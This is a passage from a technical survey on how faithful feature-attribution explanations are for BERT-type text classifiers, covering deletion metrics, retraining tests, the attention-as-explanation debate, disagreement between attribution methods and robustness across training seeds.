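In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) considered the usual objection, that the cause of a changed prediction is unclear, too weak. They argued that for one trained model the cause is clear, because replacing the words changed the prediction. They objected instead that the scores don't measure what people expect. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but training doesn't determine the model's output for kinds of input it never included, so that output depends heavily on chance factors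 such as the random seed.

They illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, which never occurred in training. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other 0.20 (these numbers are invented). The leave-one-out score of "good" is 0.05 in the first run and 0.75 in the second, although both runs learned the same thing about the word. Comprehensiveness has the same defect because it uses the same subtraction.

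Removing words in a different way can reduce the problem. Hase and colleagues compared deleting the token, replacing it with the mask token or a vector of zeros, blocking attention to it, and averaging the prediction over words that a language model would put in its place. Some of these methods produced inputs that were less unusual, but changing how the model was trained helped much more.

### Retraining after each removal

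Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic remedy in 2019, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the highest-scored features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on examples with gaps, its accuracy should no longer fall just because the gaps are unfamiliar. If accuracy falls further than after removing random features, the highest-scored features contained useful information.

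Redundant words can make a correct attribution method fail this test. Suppose a classifier relies on "superb" and the method correctly identifies that word. A new classifier trained without "superb" can learn to use "wonderful" instead. Its accuracy stays high, and the method appears to have picked an unimportant word.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tried to fix this with Recursive ROAR, which removes some tokens, retrains the classifier, computes new attribution scores for it, and repeats. "Wonderful" gets a high score in the second round, so it is removed too. They tested four attribution methods on eight datasets with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and with LSTMs that use attention. A method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, which contradicted earlier evaluations but fits Jacovi and Goldberg's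 view that no method is faithful everywhere.

Retraining tests new classifiers rather than the one whose predictions need explaining. If accuracy falls, the removed words carried information about the label that a classifier can learn to use, but the original classifier may have ignored some of it. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can assess only a large set of explanations together, not an individual one. Removing words in steps of 10% also requires about ten extra training runs for each method on each dataset.

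The positions of the masks can also reveal the class. If an attribution method tends to pick words near the end of positive reviews and near the start of negative ones, a classifier retrained on the masked reviews could learn to predict the class from where the masks are. Its accuracy would then stay high even if the method had found every word that mattered.

### Training one classifier on incomplete texts

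Another remedy is to train a classifier on texts with missing words from the start, then use that same classifier for both predictions and tests. Hase and colleagues' version, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of every training text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Average accuracy on six datasets fell by just 0.7 percentage points.

One paper's supplement compares ordinary and specially trained classifiers on 500 film-review sentences. The sentences were short enough to try every possible selection of tokens and so find the best result that any explanation could achieve. Random search, which tries many selections at random and keeps the best, came very close to that result.

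| Explanation | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, special training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.98 | 5.92 | 52.42 | 45.75 |
| Random search | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |
| Best possible | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.29 | 49.26 |

Special training lowered LIME's comprehensiveness by 6.7 points, whereas replacing LIME's choice of tokens with the best possible one would have raised the original score by only 3.9. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, so on this dataset the unusual inputs may have distorted the size of the scores but not the comparison between methods. Some of the drop may also be real, because the two classifiers may have learned to rely on different words.

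*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines this idea with the recursive test. It first trains the classifier on masked texts. It then masks a fixed share of the highest-scored tokens, such as 10%, computes new attribution scores for the masked text, and repeats these two steps until every token is masked. At each step, a statistical test called MaSF checks whether the masked input still resembles the training inputs. An attribution method counts as faithful only if performance is worse than after masking random tokens. The procedure is the same as Recursive ROAR without the retraining.

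This solves the problem for people who are about to train a classifier, but not for someone who has to explain an existing BERT classifier's predictions, because further training with masks would produce a different model. Random training masks are also a poor match for the masks in a test. They seldom remove all the praise from a review and leave everything else, whereas masking the words that a good attribution method ranks highest does. MaSF can flag such inputs but does not prevent them.

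Computing new scores after every deletion also changes what the test measures. Suppose a method gives the toy review the scores (1, 0, 0.2), assigning "superb" all the credit for the shared praise. Without new scores, the test deletes "superb" and "witty" first, and the output falls by 0.2. If the method is applied again after "superb" is deleted, it can give "wonderful" a score of 1, and deleting "wonderful" then lowers the output by 1.0. The method passes, but a user would have seen only the first explanation, in which "wonderful" had a score of 0.

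### Soft masking and retained information

Zhao and Aletras proposed soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2023. These erase a random part of each token's embedding instead of removing a few tokens completely, and the amount erased depends on the token's attribution score. If a token's score is 0.8, soft sufficiency keeps about 80% of its embedding, or 614 of BERT's 768 numbers, and soft comprehensiveness keeps about 20%. Both metrics therefore use the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

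Soft masking avoids large gaps, but fine-tuning does not prepare BERT for randomly damaged embeddings either, so soft masking may reduce the out-of-distribution problem rather than remove it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identified a new bias that soft masking introduces. Attribution scores determine how much text is kept, so methods with higher average scores keep more.

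Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.81 and 0.49. The second scores are the squares of the first, so both methods rank the tokens identically. But soft sufficiency keeps 80% of the input on average for the first method and 65% for the second. The first will tend to look better simply because the model receives more of the input.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a fixed target π:

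$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here m is the number of tokens. With a target of 0.8, the first method needs α = 1. The second needs α = 0.5, which changes its values from 0.81 and 0.49 to 0.9 and 0.7, so both methods get the same result. Repeating the test for targets between 0 and 1 gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the method's results.

The paper that introduced the attribution method Grad-ELLM tested the measures on Llama and Mistral, which are text generators, not on BERT. Grad-ELLM did well on the corrected comprehensiveness measure, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The correction requires scores between 0 and 1, so negative scores must first be rescaled or discarded. The measures then evaluate the altered scores, not the ones a user would see.

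Huang and Chan run the test in two ways. In one, the model recomputes its attention weights from the damaged input, and in the other, it keeps the weights from the original text. Keeping the weights would presumably favour methods such as CP-LRP, which also treat them as fixed.

### Comparing one model with another

Some researchers have compared average deletion scores across models and treated the higher-scoring model as more interpretable. Crothers and colleagues tested this practice with BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. They ranked tokens by Integrated Gradients score, replaced them from the highest down until the predicted class changed, and defined fidelity as 1 minus the average share of tokens replaced. The table gives BERT's result first in each pair. F1 measures classification performance, and its best possible value is 1.

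| Dataset | F1, BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT / RoBERTa | Texts whose class never changed, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review phrases | 0.910 / 0.920 | 0.491 / 0.455 | 35% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.903 / 0.907 | 0.304 / 0.118 | 9% / 86% |
| Civil Comments | 0.836 / 0.830 | 0.103 / 0.050 | 88% / 94% |
| Climate tweets | 0.650 / 0.746 | 0.678 / 0.722 | 5.5% / 14% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two models classified almost equally well, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice RoBERTa's. The task was to detect toxic comments, and about 91% of the comments were harmless. Removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so RoBERTa was usually right to keep its prediction, but doing so lowered its fidelity score. The samples were fairly small, at around 200 texts for each model and dataset, but a difference between 9% and 86% is too large to be explained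 by sample size.

Fidelity can also vary greatly within one architecture. Crothers and colleagues retrained BERT with texts that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes. Its fidelity on ordinary Civil Comments rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.81, depending on the kind of attack. They concluded that deletion scores are meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model, but not for comparing the interpretability of different models.

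An attribution method's results can also differ between groups of texts. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six attribution methods on four BERT-type models and GPT-2. For one dataset, the models had to identify the gender in 1,610 pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". The researchers measured hard and soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, along with complexity and robustness. They found that every method could give significantly different results for male and female sentences. The differences persisted in models trained only on unbiased data, so the researchers attributed them mainly to the explanation methods.

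Deletion could produce such a difference even if every explanation were correct. Suppose a classifier is 98% sure of the right gender in both sentences, and an attribution method correctly highlights the pronouns. With the pronouns masked, nothing in the sentence indicates gender, but the two probabilities must still add up to 1. If the classifier then gives "male" 0.7 and "female" 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.28 for the male sentence and 0.68 for the female one. The gap comes from the probabilities the model assigns when the gender cue is missing, which can be uneven even if the training data were balanced.

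*Normalized AOPC* (2024) addresses differences between models by taking account of the lowest and highest AOPC that each model allows:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

For the three-word classifier $f$, with L = 3, the worst deletion order has an AOPC of 0.35 and the best has 0.55. Integrated Gradients therefore gets a normalised score of 1 and leave-one-out gets 0.25. The output of a second classifier, $g=1.2\,x_1x_2x_3$, drops from 1.2 to zero as soon as any word is missing, so every deletion order has an AOPC of 0.90. On the raw scale, a random explanation of $g$ therefore scores higher than the best possible explanation of $f$.

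For g, the normalised score is zero divided by zero, which is awkward but reasonable because deletion cannot distinguish good explanations of g from bad ones. Finding the two limits is the greater practical difficulty, because an exact calculation needs the output for every possible selection of tokens, as exact Shapley values do. *Normalized AOPC* acknowledges the need for a faster measure. Normalisation also does not fix the problem of odd inputs, since the limits come from the same masked texts as the score.

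### Searching for the best score

The best possible values in Hase and colleagues' experiment raise the question of why anyone would need an attribution method if comprehensiveness measures the quality of an explanation. One could instead search directly for the tokens whose removal lowers the probability most. Zhou and Shah made this argument in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2023) and used a search procedure to optimise the measures.

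Hase and colleagues had already built several such searches. The most successful, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random selections of tokens. It repeatedly swaps kept tokens for removed ones, accepting a swap only if it improves the score. With a budget of 1,000 forward passes, it was the only method that consistently beat random search on six datasets. Its lead over the second-best method reached 17 points for comprehensiveness. Even with a quarter of the budget, search methods beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and lost in 8.

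One response is to accept the result and define an explanation as whatever a search finds. This definition is consistent and describes a real property of the model, namely which removals would change its output most. But a search can also exploit the model's strange behaviour on incomplete texts. Crothers and colleagues note that masking tokens until the class changes resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone looks for small edits that make a model fail. Among thousands of masked versions of a long review, a search may find one that the model misclassifies for reasons unrelated to how it classified the original. Hase and colleagues' special training should reduce this risk, but they do not claim that it removes all influence of the seed.

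A high deletion score is weak evidence that an attribution method is faithful if the method was designed to maximise that score. Such a method needs a different kind of test.

A search selects a separate set of tokens for each set size, and these sets need not fit into one ranking. In the toy review, the best single word to remove is "witty", but the best pair is "superb" and "wonderful". No ranking can put "witty" first and have the other two words as its top pair, so any attribution method that gives one score per word must fall short of the best result at one of the two sizes.

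## Comparisons between methods

Two attribution methods can do equally well in a deletion test and still highlight different words. Some researchers therefore run several methods on the same prediction and measure how similarly they rank the input tokens. On BERT-type classifiers, the rankings usually differ greatly. Researchers first used such comparisons to judge attention weights. They assumed that a faithful explanation should agree with established methods, but this assumption has since lost much of its support.

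### Kendall's tau and top-k overlap

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of tokens is concordant if both methods rank the same one higher, and discordant if they do not. For n tokens without ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.5 means that the methods order 75% of pairs alike.

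Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, even if neither word matters to the prediction. Suppose two methods explain "The plot is dull but the acting is superb", and both rank "superb" first and "dull" second but put the other seven words in opposite orders. Then 15 pairs are concordant and 21 are discordant, so tau is −0.17. But if both methods score "superb" at 3.0, "dull" at 1.4 and the rest between 0.01 and 0.07, the two heatmaps look identical, and the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is above 0.99. The problem is worse in long texts. If two methods agree on the top ten of 200 tokens, in the same order, but rank the other 190 independently, the expected tau is only about 0.10.

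Top-k overlap ignores the unimportant words. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, call it feature agreement and define it as

$$\mathrm{FeatureAgreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

where $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the k tokens with the largest scores, regardless of sign, under methods a and b. Random rankings already give an average of k/n, so a value of 0.4 is impressive for the top 5 of 100 tokens and poor for the top 5 of 12. Their stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a token only if it has the same position in both lists. It can be misleadingly low. If one method puts an extra word first and otherwise repeats the other's ranking, every later word moves down one place. With k = 11, the lists then share ten words, but rank agreement is zero.

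### Attention weights in recurrent networks

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, started the dispute over attention weights, which researchers had often presented as showing which words a model relied on. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. One attention layer gives each vector a positive weight, and the classifier uses the weighted average. Each word therefore has a single attention score, whereas getting one from BERT-base requires combining the weights of 144 attention heads.

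They reasoned that faithful weights should correlate with gradients and leave-one-out scores. The table shows the average Kendall's tau on six of their datasets. Ranges cover the different classes.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
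| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| News, world or business | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The averaging network in the last column processes each word separately before attention combines them. Its correlations are higher than the BiLSTM's, possibly because a BiLSTM's hidden state at each word also contains information from the surrounding words. The attention weight at "acting" therefore does not apply to that word alone.

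Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could add noise to tau, but argued that the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On every dataset except SNLI, that correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though gradients and leave-one-out scores may agree partly because both measure the effect of changing the input, which attention weights do not.

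Their other experiments changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often hardly affected the output, even when one word had received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output probabilities by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering, and often found almost entirely different ones. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both sets of weights. The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes, moving attention away from the original words changed the output considerably, probably because a few words strongly indicate the disease.

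The BiLSTM's formula shows how such different weights can have the same result. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on hidden state $h_t$, the output for a two-class task is

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta\cdot h_t\Big)$$

where θ holds the classifier's weights and σ converts the logit into a probability. Suppose the recurrent layer has spread the negative verdict through the sentence, so that $\theta\cdot h_t$ lies between −4.7 and −4.5 at every position. Any attention weights then give a logit in that range and a probability of about 0.01. Because a confident model's probability barely moves, the tolerance of 0.01 also permits large changes in the logit, such as from −4.6 to −7.

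### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, repeated and modified Jain and Wallace's experiments using their released code. According to Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation tests as valid but thought that the experiments with shuffled and alternative weights could not support the claim in Jain and Wallace's title.

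Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether each task needed attention by comparing the usual model with one whose attention weights were equal. If the usual model was not significantly better, they dropped the dataset, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Neely and colleagues later ran a similar check on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent.

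| Dataset | BiLSTM, equal weights | BiLSTM, learned weights | DistilBERT, equal weights | DistilBERT, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 87.4 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| SST-2 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 66.7 | 59.9 | 77.9 |
| Quora | 82.9 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 88.8 |
| SNLI | 80.4 | 80.7 | 77.0 | 87.1 |

The BiLSTM barely benefited from learned attention on any dataset, so it is unsurprising that its attention weights can change without changing its predictions. DistilBERT needed learned attention much more, especially on the three sentence-pair datasets, where using equal weights lowered its performance by 6 to 18 percentage points. Results on how freely a BiLSTM's attention weights can be changed may therefore not apply to BERT. One caution about this check, from Neely and colleagues, is that a model without learned attention may solve the task in another way.

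Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained attention layer could have produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained one adversarial model for a whole dataset to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. It succeeded, but its weights were closer to the originals than Jain and Wallace's were.

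As a further test, they transferred the weights to a simple network that handles each word separately and averages the results. The network classified better with the original weights than with the adversarial ones. This is evidence that the trained weights mark words that are informative about the label. It does not establish that the BiLSTM relied on those words, since the BiLSTM could have got the same information from other hidden states.

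They concluded that attention weights are not the one true account of how inputs lead to outputs, but that the experiments had not shown that attention is no explanation at all. Later evidence remained mixed. Chaszczewicz reports that Serrano and Smith (2019) could flip a decision more easily by removing inputs with high gradients than by removing those with high attention, while Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found attention more explanatory on other kinds of task. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still considered the debate unsettled. They described attention as at best a partial attribution, because it does not show why the attended tokens matter for the prediction.

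### Five attribution methods on DistilBERT

By 2022, several researchers had adopted Jain and Wallace's correlation test, citing higher agreement with gradients or similar scores as evidence that a new attention method was faithful. Neely and colleagues tested whether the established methods agreed with each other. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP with attention rollout on DistilBERT and with raw attention weights on a BiLSTM. They used five datasets: IMDb and SST-2 for sentiment, MNLI and SNLI for deciding whether one sentence implies another, and Quora for recognising duplicate questions. They trained each model from three seeds and explained 500 test examples per run, using padding tokens as the baseline where a method needed one.

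The table gives the average Kendall's tau, with DistilBERT first in each pair and the BiLSTM second. "Attention" means rollout for DistilBERT.

| Methods compared | IMDb | SST-2 | MNLI | Quora | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 0.14 / 0.73 | 0.05 / 0.87 | 0.22 / 0.50 | 0.06 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.25 |
| LIME, Integrated Gradients | 0.11 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
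| GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP | 0.11 / 0.70 | 0.04 / 0.81 | 0.18 / 0.40 | 0.05 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP | 0.55 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.97 | 0.48 / 0.81 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.65 |
| DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP | 0.48 / 0.86 | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.58 |
| Attention, Integrated Gradients | 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.26 |
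| Attention, DeepLIFT | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.09 | 0.22 / 0.32 |

On SST-2, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT put about 93% of token pairs in the same order for the BiLSTM but only 52% for DistilBERT, barely more than chance. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate, so the difference is not explained by one of them failing to learn the task. For DistilBERT, Kendall's τ between the two methods averaged 0.05 but varied widely across sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

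The mathematics of the two methods offers a partial explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a theorem under which DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give equivalent scores for inputs close to the baseline, if the model meets certain conditions. These include having monotone activation functions, which never fall as their input rises, and no residual connections. DistilBERT violates both conditions. A BiLSTM does not fully satisfy the conditions either, because its gates multiply signals together, so the theorem does not guarantee the high agreement observed between the methods on sentiment.

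Some of the disagreement between methods on DistilBERT may come from approximation. With the same baseline and enough samples, GradientSHAP would give the same scores as Integrated Gradients. Yet their tau on SST-2 was 0.50, which means they ordered a quarter of all token pairs differently. This difference must come from sampling error, different baselines or both, rather than from different definitions of importance.

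The low correlations undermine Jain and Wallace's test as evidence against attention. On all five datasets, DistilBERT's attention rollout agreed better with DeepLIFT than Integrated Gradients did, so a researcher who used DeepLIFT as the standard would have to conclude that rollout was the more faithful of the two. With LIME as the standard, Integrated Gradients would appear more faithful on SST-2 and SNLI, and rollout on the other three datasets.

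Methods based on Shapley values can also disagree with each other. Neely and colleagues also tested attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much can flow from each token to the output. Other researchers had proved that attention flow gives Shapley values, which GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP are meant to give too. On SST-2, attention flow had a tau of 0.08 with GradientSHAP and 0.12 with DeepSHAP. These low correlations are compatible with the proof, because attention flow divides up the total flow through the attention weights, while the SHAP methods divide up the classifier's output.

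### Similar heatmaps with a correlation near zero

Neely and colleagues advised researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention explanations. It is hard to see why attention should have to agree with the established methods if those methods do not agree with each other.

They also showed that tau can be low even when explanations look obviously similar. For one SST-2 sentence, almost every method except Integrated Gradients highlighted "technically", and the heatmaps looked roughly alike, but the average tau across all methods was 0.01. The average was nearly the same, 0.05, for an MNLI example where the methods highlighted different words, so tau alone could not show whether a user would notice the difference.

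However, noise among unimportant words cannot fully explain DistilBERT's low averages. Neely and colleagues report similar results with Pearson correlations, which depend much less on the order of near-zero scores. The low averages therefore probably include many cases like the MNLI example.

Their most general objection is that agreement tests assume a single ideal ranking. If two words together create a contradiction between sentences, there may be no fact about which matters more. Two methods can then rank different words first without either being wrong.

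Their alternative is less convincing. They recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly together with diagnostic tests such as those of Atanasova and colleagues. People can judge only plausibility by intuition, so they may reject a method that correctly reveals a shortcut the classifier uses.

### How data scientists choose between explanations

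Krishna and colleagues found that data scientists often choose this way. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared directly.

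The researchers then measured disagreement on several kinds of data. For text, they used an LSTM that sorted news items into four topics with 91% accuracy, and explained its predictions on 7,600 test items with LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. They set k to 11, a quarter of the average length, so random rankings would have a feature agreement of about 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02. Gradient and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but the measure is so strict that this overstates the disagreement. LIME's Spearman rank correlations with other methods ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's from 0.2 to 0.4. Spearman correlations are usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same rankings.

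Agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP depended heavily on the features. On images divided into a limited number of regions, their rank correlation was 0.90. Text has more features to rank, and the methods have to estimate a separate score for every word from a sample of 500 altered texts. Limited sampling may therefore explain part of their disagreement on text, although Krishna and colleagues found that larger samples did not change the scores significantly.

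In a second study, 25 researchers and data scientists saw pairs of explanations for a network that predicted whether criminal defendants had a high risk of reoffending. The data had only seven features, so the explanations were much simpler than for text. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they could choose one or answer that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7% of the time. Their reasons included a preference for one method's theory or for the more recent paper (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons is evidence about what the network did in that case.

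Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday work (12 of 14) described an arbitrary rule or no way of resolving disagreements. Seven people had personal rules of thumb, five did not know what to do, and the other two proposed measuring how well the explanation fitted the model. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but several participants asked researchers for guidance, which suggests that no standard procedure had reached them by 2022.

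### Ways to reduce disagreement

A fixed k can itself create disagreement. Suppose only "superb" matters in the nine-word review and two methods both rank it first, but order the other words randomly. With k = 1, their overlap is 1. With k = 4, the average overlap falls to 0.53 because each method has to fill three places with irrelevant words. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) estimates k separately for each sentence from how the scores rise and fall along the text. With a fixed k on a sentence-pair task, the plain gradient and the methods that perturb the input agreed best with other methods and with people. A variable k removed their advantage, mainly by improving the agreement of Integrated Gradients and gradient × input.

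In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), the same researchers examined which words each method chose. Different methods systematically preferred different classes of words, so the disagreement was not just random. The methods disagreed less when compared on phrases instead of single tokens. If one method highlights "superb" and another highlights "performance" in "a superb performance", they share no tokens, even though both words belong to the same phrase. But larger units also raise agreement by chance. Two methods that each pick one of 20 words at random agree 5% of the time, but if the words form five equal phrases, they pick the same phrase 20% of the time. Phrase-level agreement is useful to someone who only needs to know which part of a sentence mattered, but it cannot show whether the model responded to the adjective or the noun.

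Changing the classifier's training can also increase agreement. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022), Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder found that regularisation techniques meant to make attention more faithful also made other attribution methods agree more. Regularisation adds a penalty to training that discourages an undesirable property of the model. Neely and colleagues describe a penalty from earlier work on BiLSTMs that discourages hidden states from all pointing in similar directions, because such states allowed very different attention weights to produce the same output. Jukić and colleagues also argued that Pearson correlation suits these comparisons better than rank correlation, and found very low agreement on the examples the model learned most easily.

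*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanations to the training objective, so that developers can control how much the explanations disagree. After such training, agreement loses most of its value as independent evidence of faithfulness, because the training produced it. The explanations may have become more accurate, or the model may have changed in a way that makes two methods with a shared weakness agree. Retraining also does not settle a disagreement about an existing classifier's prediction.

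### What agreement and disagreement can show

Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported disagreements between attribution methods are uninformative about the model. Each method depends on choices that users seldom see, including the value function (which defines the output when some tokens are absent), the baseline, the path from baseline to input, and the distribution of perturbed texts on which the method tests the model. They hold that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. A plain gradient and KernelSHAP do not share them, so there is no reason to expect their scores to match.

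They propose that users first confirm that both methods explain the same output, such as the logit for "positive", and score the same units, such as tokens rather than whole words. Users should then compare value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error by rerunning it with a larger budget. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement. Neely and colleagues' comparison of Integrated Gradients with GradientSHAP is a good candidate for the approximation error check.

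A disagreement between methods that define importance differently can still reveal something about the model. If each token adds its own amount to the output, whatever the other tokens are, then leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values give identical scores when they use the same baseline. So if exact calculations with a common baseline differ, the effects of at least some tokens must depend on other tokens. In the three-word example, "superb" scored 0 with one method and 0.5 with another because "wonderful" could replace it, and neither score alone showed this redundancy.

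This may partly explain why the methods agree less on DistilBERT than on a BiLSTM, and why Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks than for logistic regression, a much simpler model. But sampling error and rapidly changing gradients would produce the same pattern, so a low tau does not by itself prove that words interact.

When two methods estimate the same quantity with the same choices but disagree, at least one estimate is inaccurate. The disagreement does not show which one, but a direct test of the model often can. The test takes three forward passes: one without the first method's top word, one without the second's, and one without both. The results show whether either word is enough to maintain the prediction, subject to the usual doubts about incomplete texts.

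Agreement between methods is easy to overrate because related methods share errors. With the unsuitable baseline (0.5, 0.5, 0) from the three-word example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give "superb" and "wonderful" a score of zero. Agreement is stronger evidence that a word mattered when the methods rely on different assumptions, as a gradient method and a word-removal method do, because the same mistake is less likely to affect both. Even then, a word that both methods rank low may be important if another word can take its place.

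## Tests that change the seed, the weights or the wording

The comparisons between methods kept the classifier and the text fixed. Researchers can also test a single method by changing, for example, the fine-tuning seed, the network's weights or a few words of the text, and checking whether the scores respond as they should.

### Two classifiers from different seeds

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and smaller, faster versions of both. Their four datasets contained financial headlines, film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDb) and short biographies labelled with 28 occupations. For each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, they explained predictions on 1,000 test texts using the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), Integrated Gradients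 and KernelSHAP. For the three gradient-based methods, they reduced each token's vector to its L2 norm.

For the seed test, they trained each classifier again with the same data and settings but different starting weights in the classification head. The two versions predicted the same class for 88% to 98% of texts. On texts where the predictions matched, Zafar and colleagues took the highest-scored quarter of the tokens under each classifier and measured their overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

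$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A and B are the two sets of tokens. If they are the same size, a J of 0.5 means they share two thirds of their tokens. Random sets would have a J of about 0.14. Both classifiers rated a sentence beginning "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. The gradient picked six tokens for each classifier, but only "at" and "yarn" appeared in both, so J was 2/10, or 0.2. For another sentence, the two sets were identical.

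Averaged over the 16 combinations, J was 0.68 for the gradient, 0.67 for SmoothGrad, 0.56 for Integrated Gradients and 0.65 for KernelSHAP. Zafar and colleagues concluded that the methods had failed. They based the test on implementation invariance and regarded each pair of classifiers as computing almost the same function.

The gradient and Integrated Gradients depend only on how the output varies with the embeddings, so they satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two classifiers that compute the same function get identical scores. Classifiers that get different scores from either method must therefore compute different functions. They could differ in their probabilities, or in their response to embeddings that lie between those of real words, and still agree on nearly every label. KernelSHAP depends only on the outputs for partly masked texts, so its scores differ either because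 those outputs differ or because of sampling error.

Changing the seed replaced a noticeable share of the top tokens even though the two BERT classifiers in each pair shared at least ten of their 12 layers. Zafar and colleagues had fine-tuned at most the last two layers of the pretrained network.

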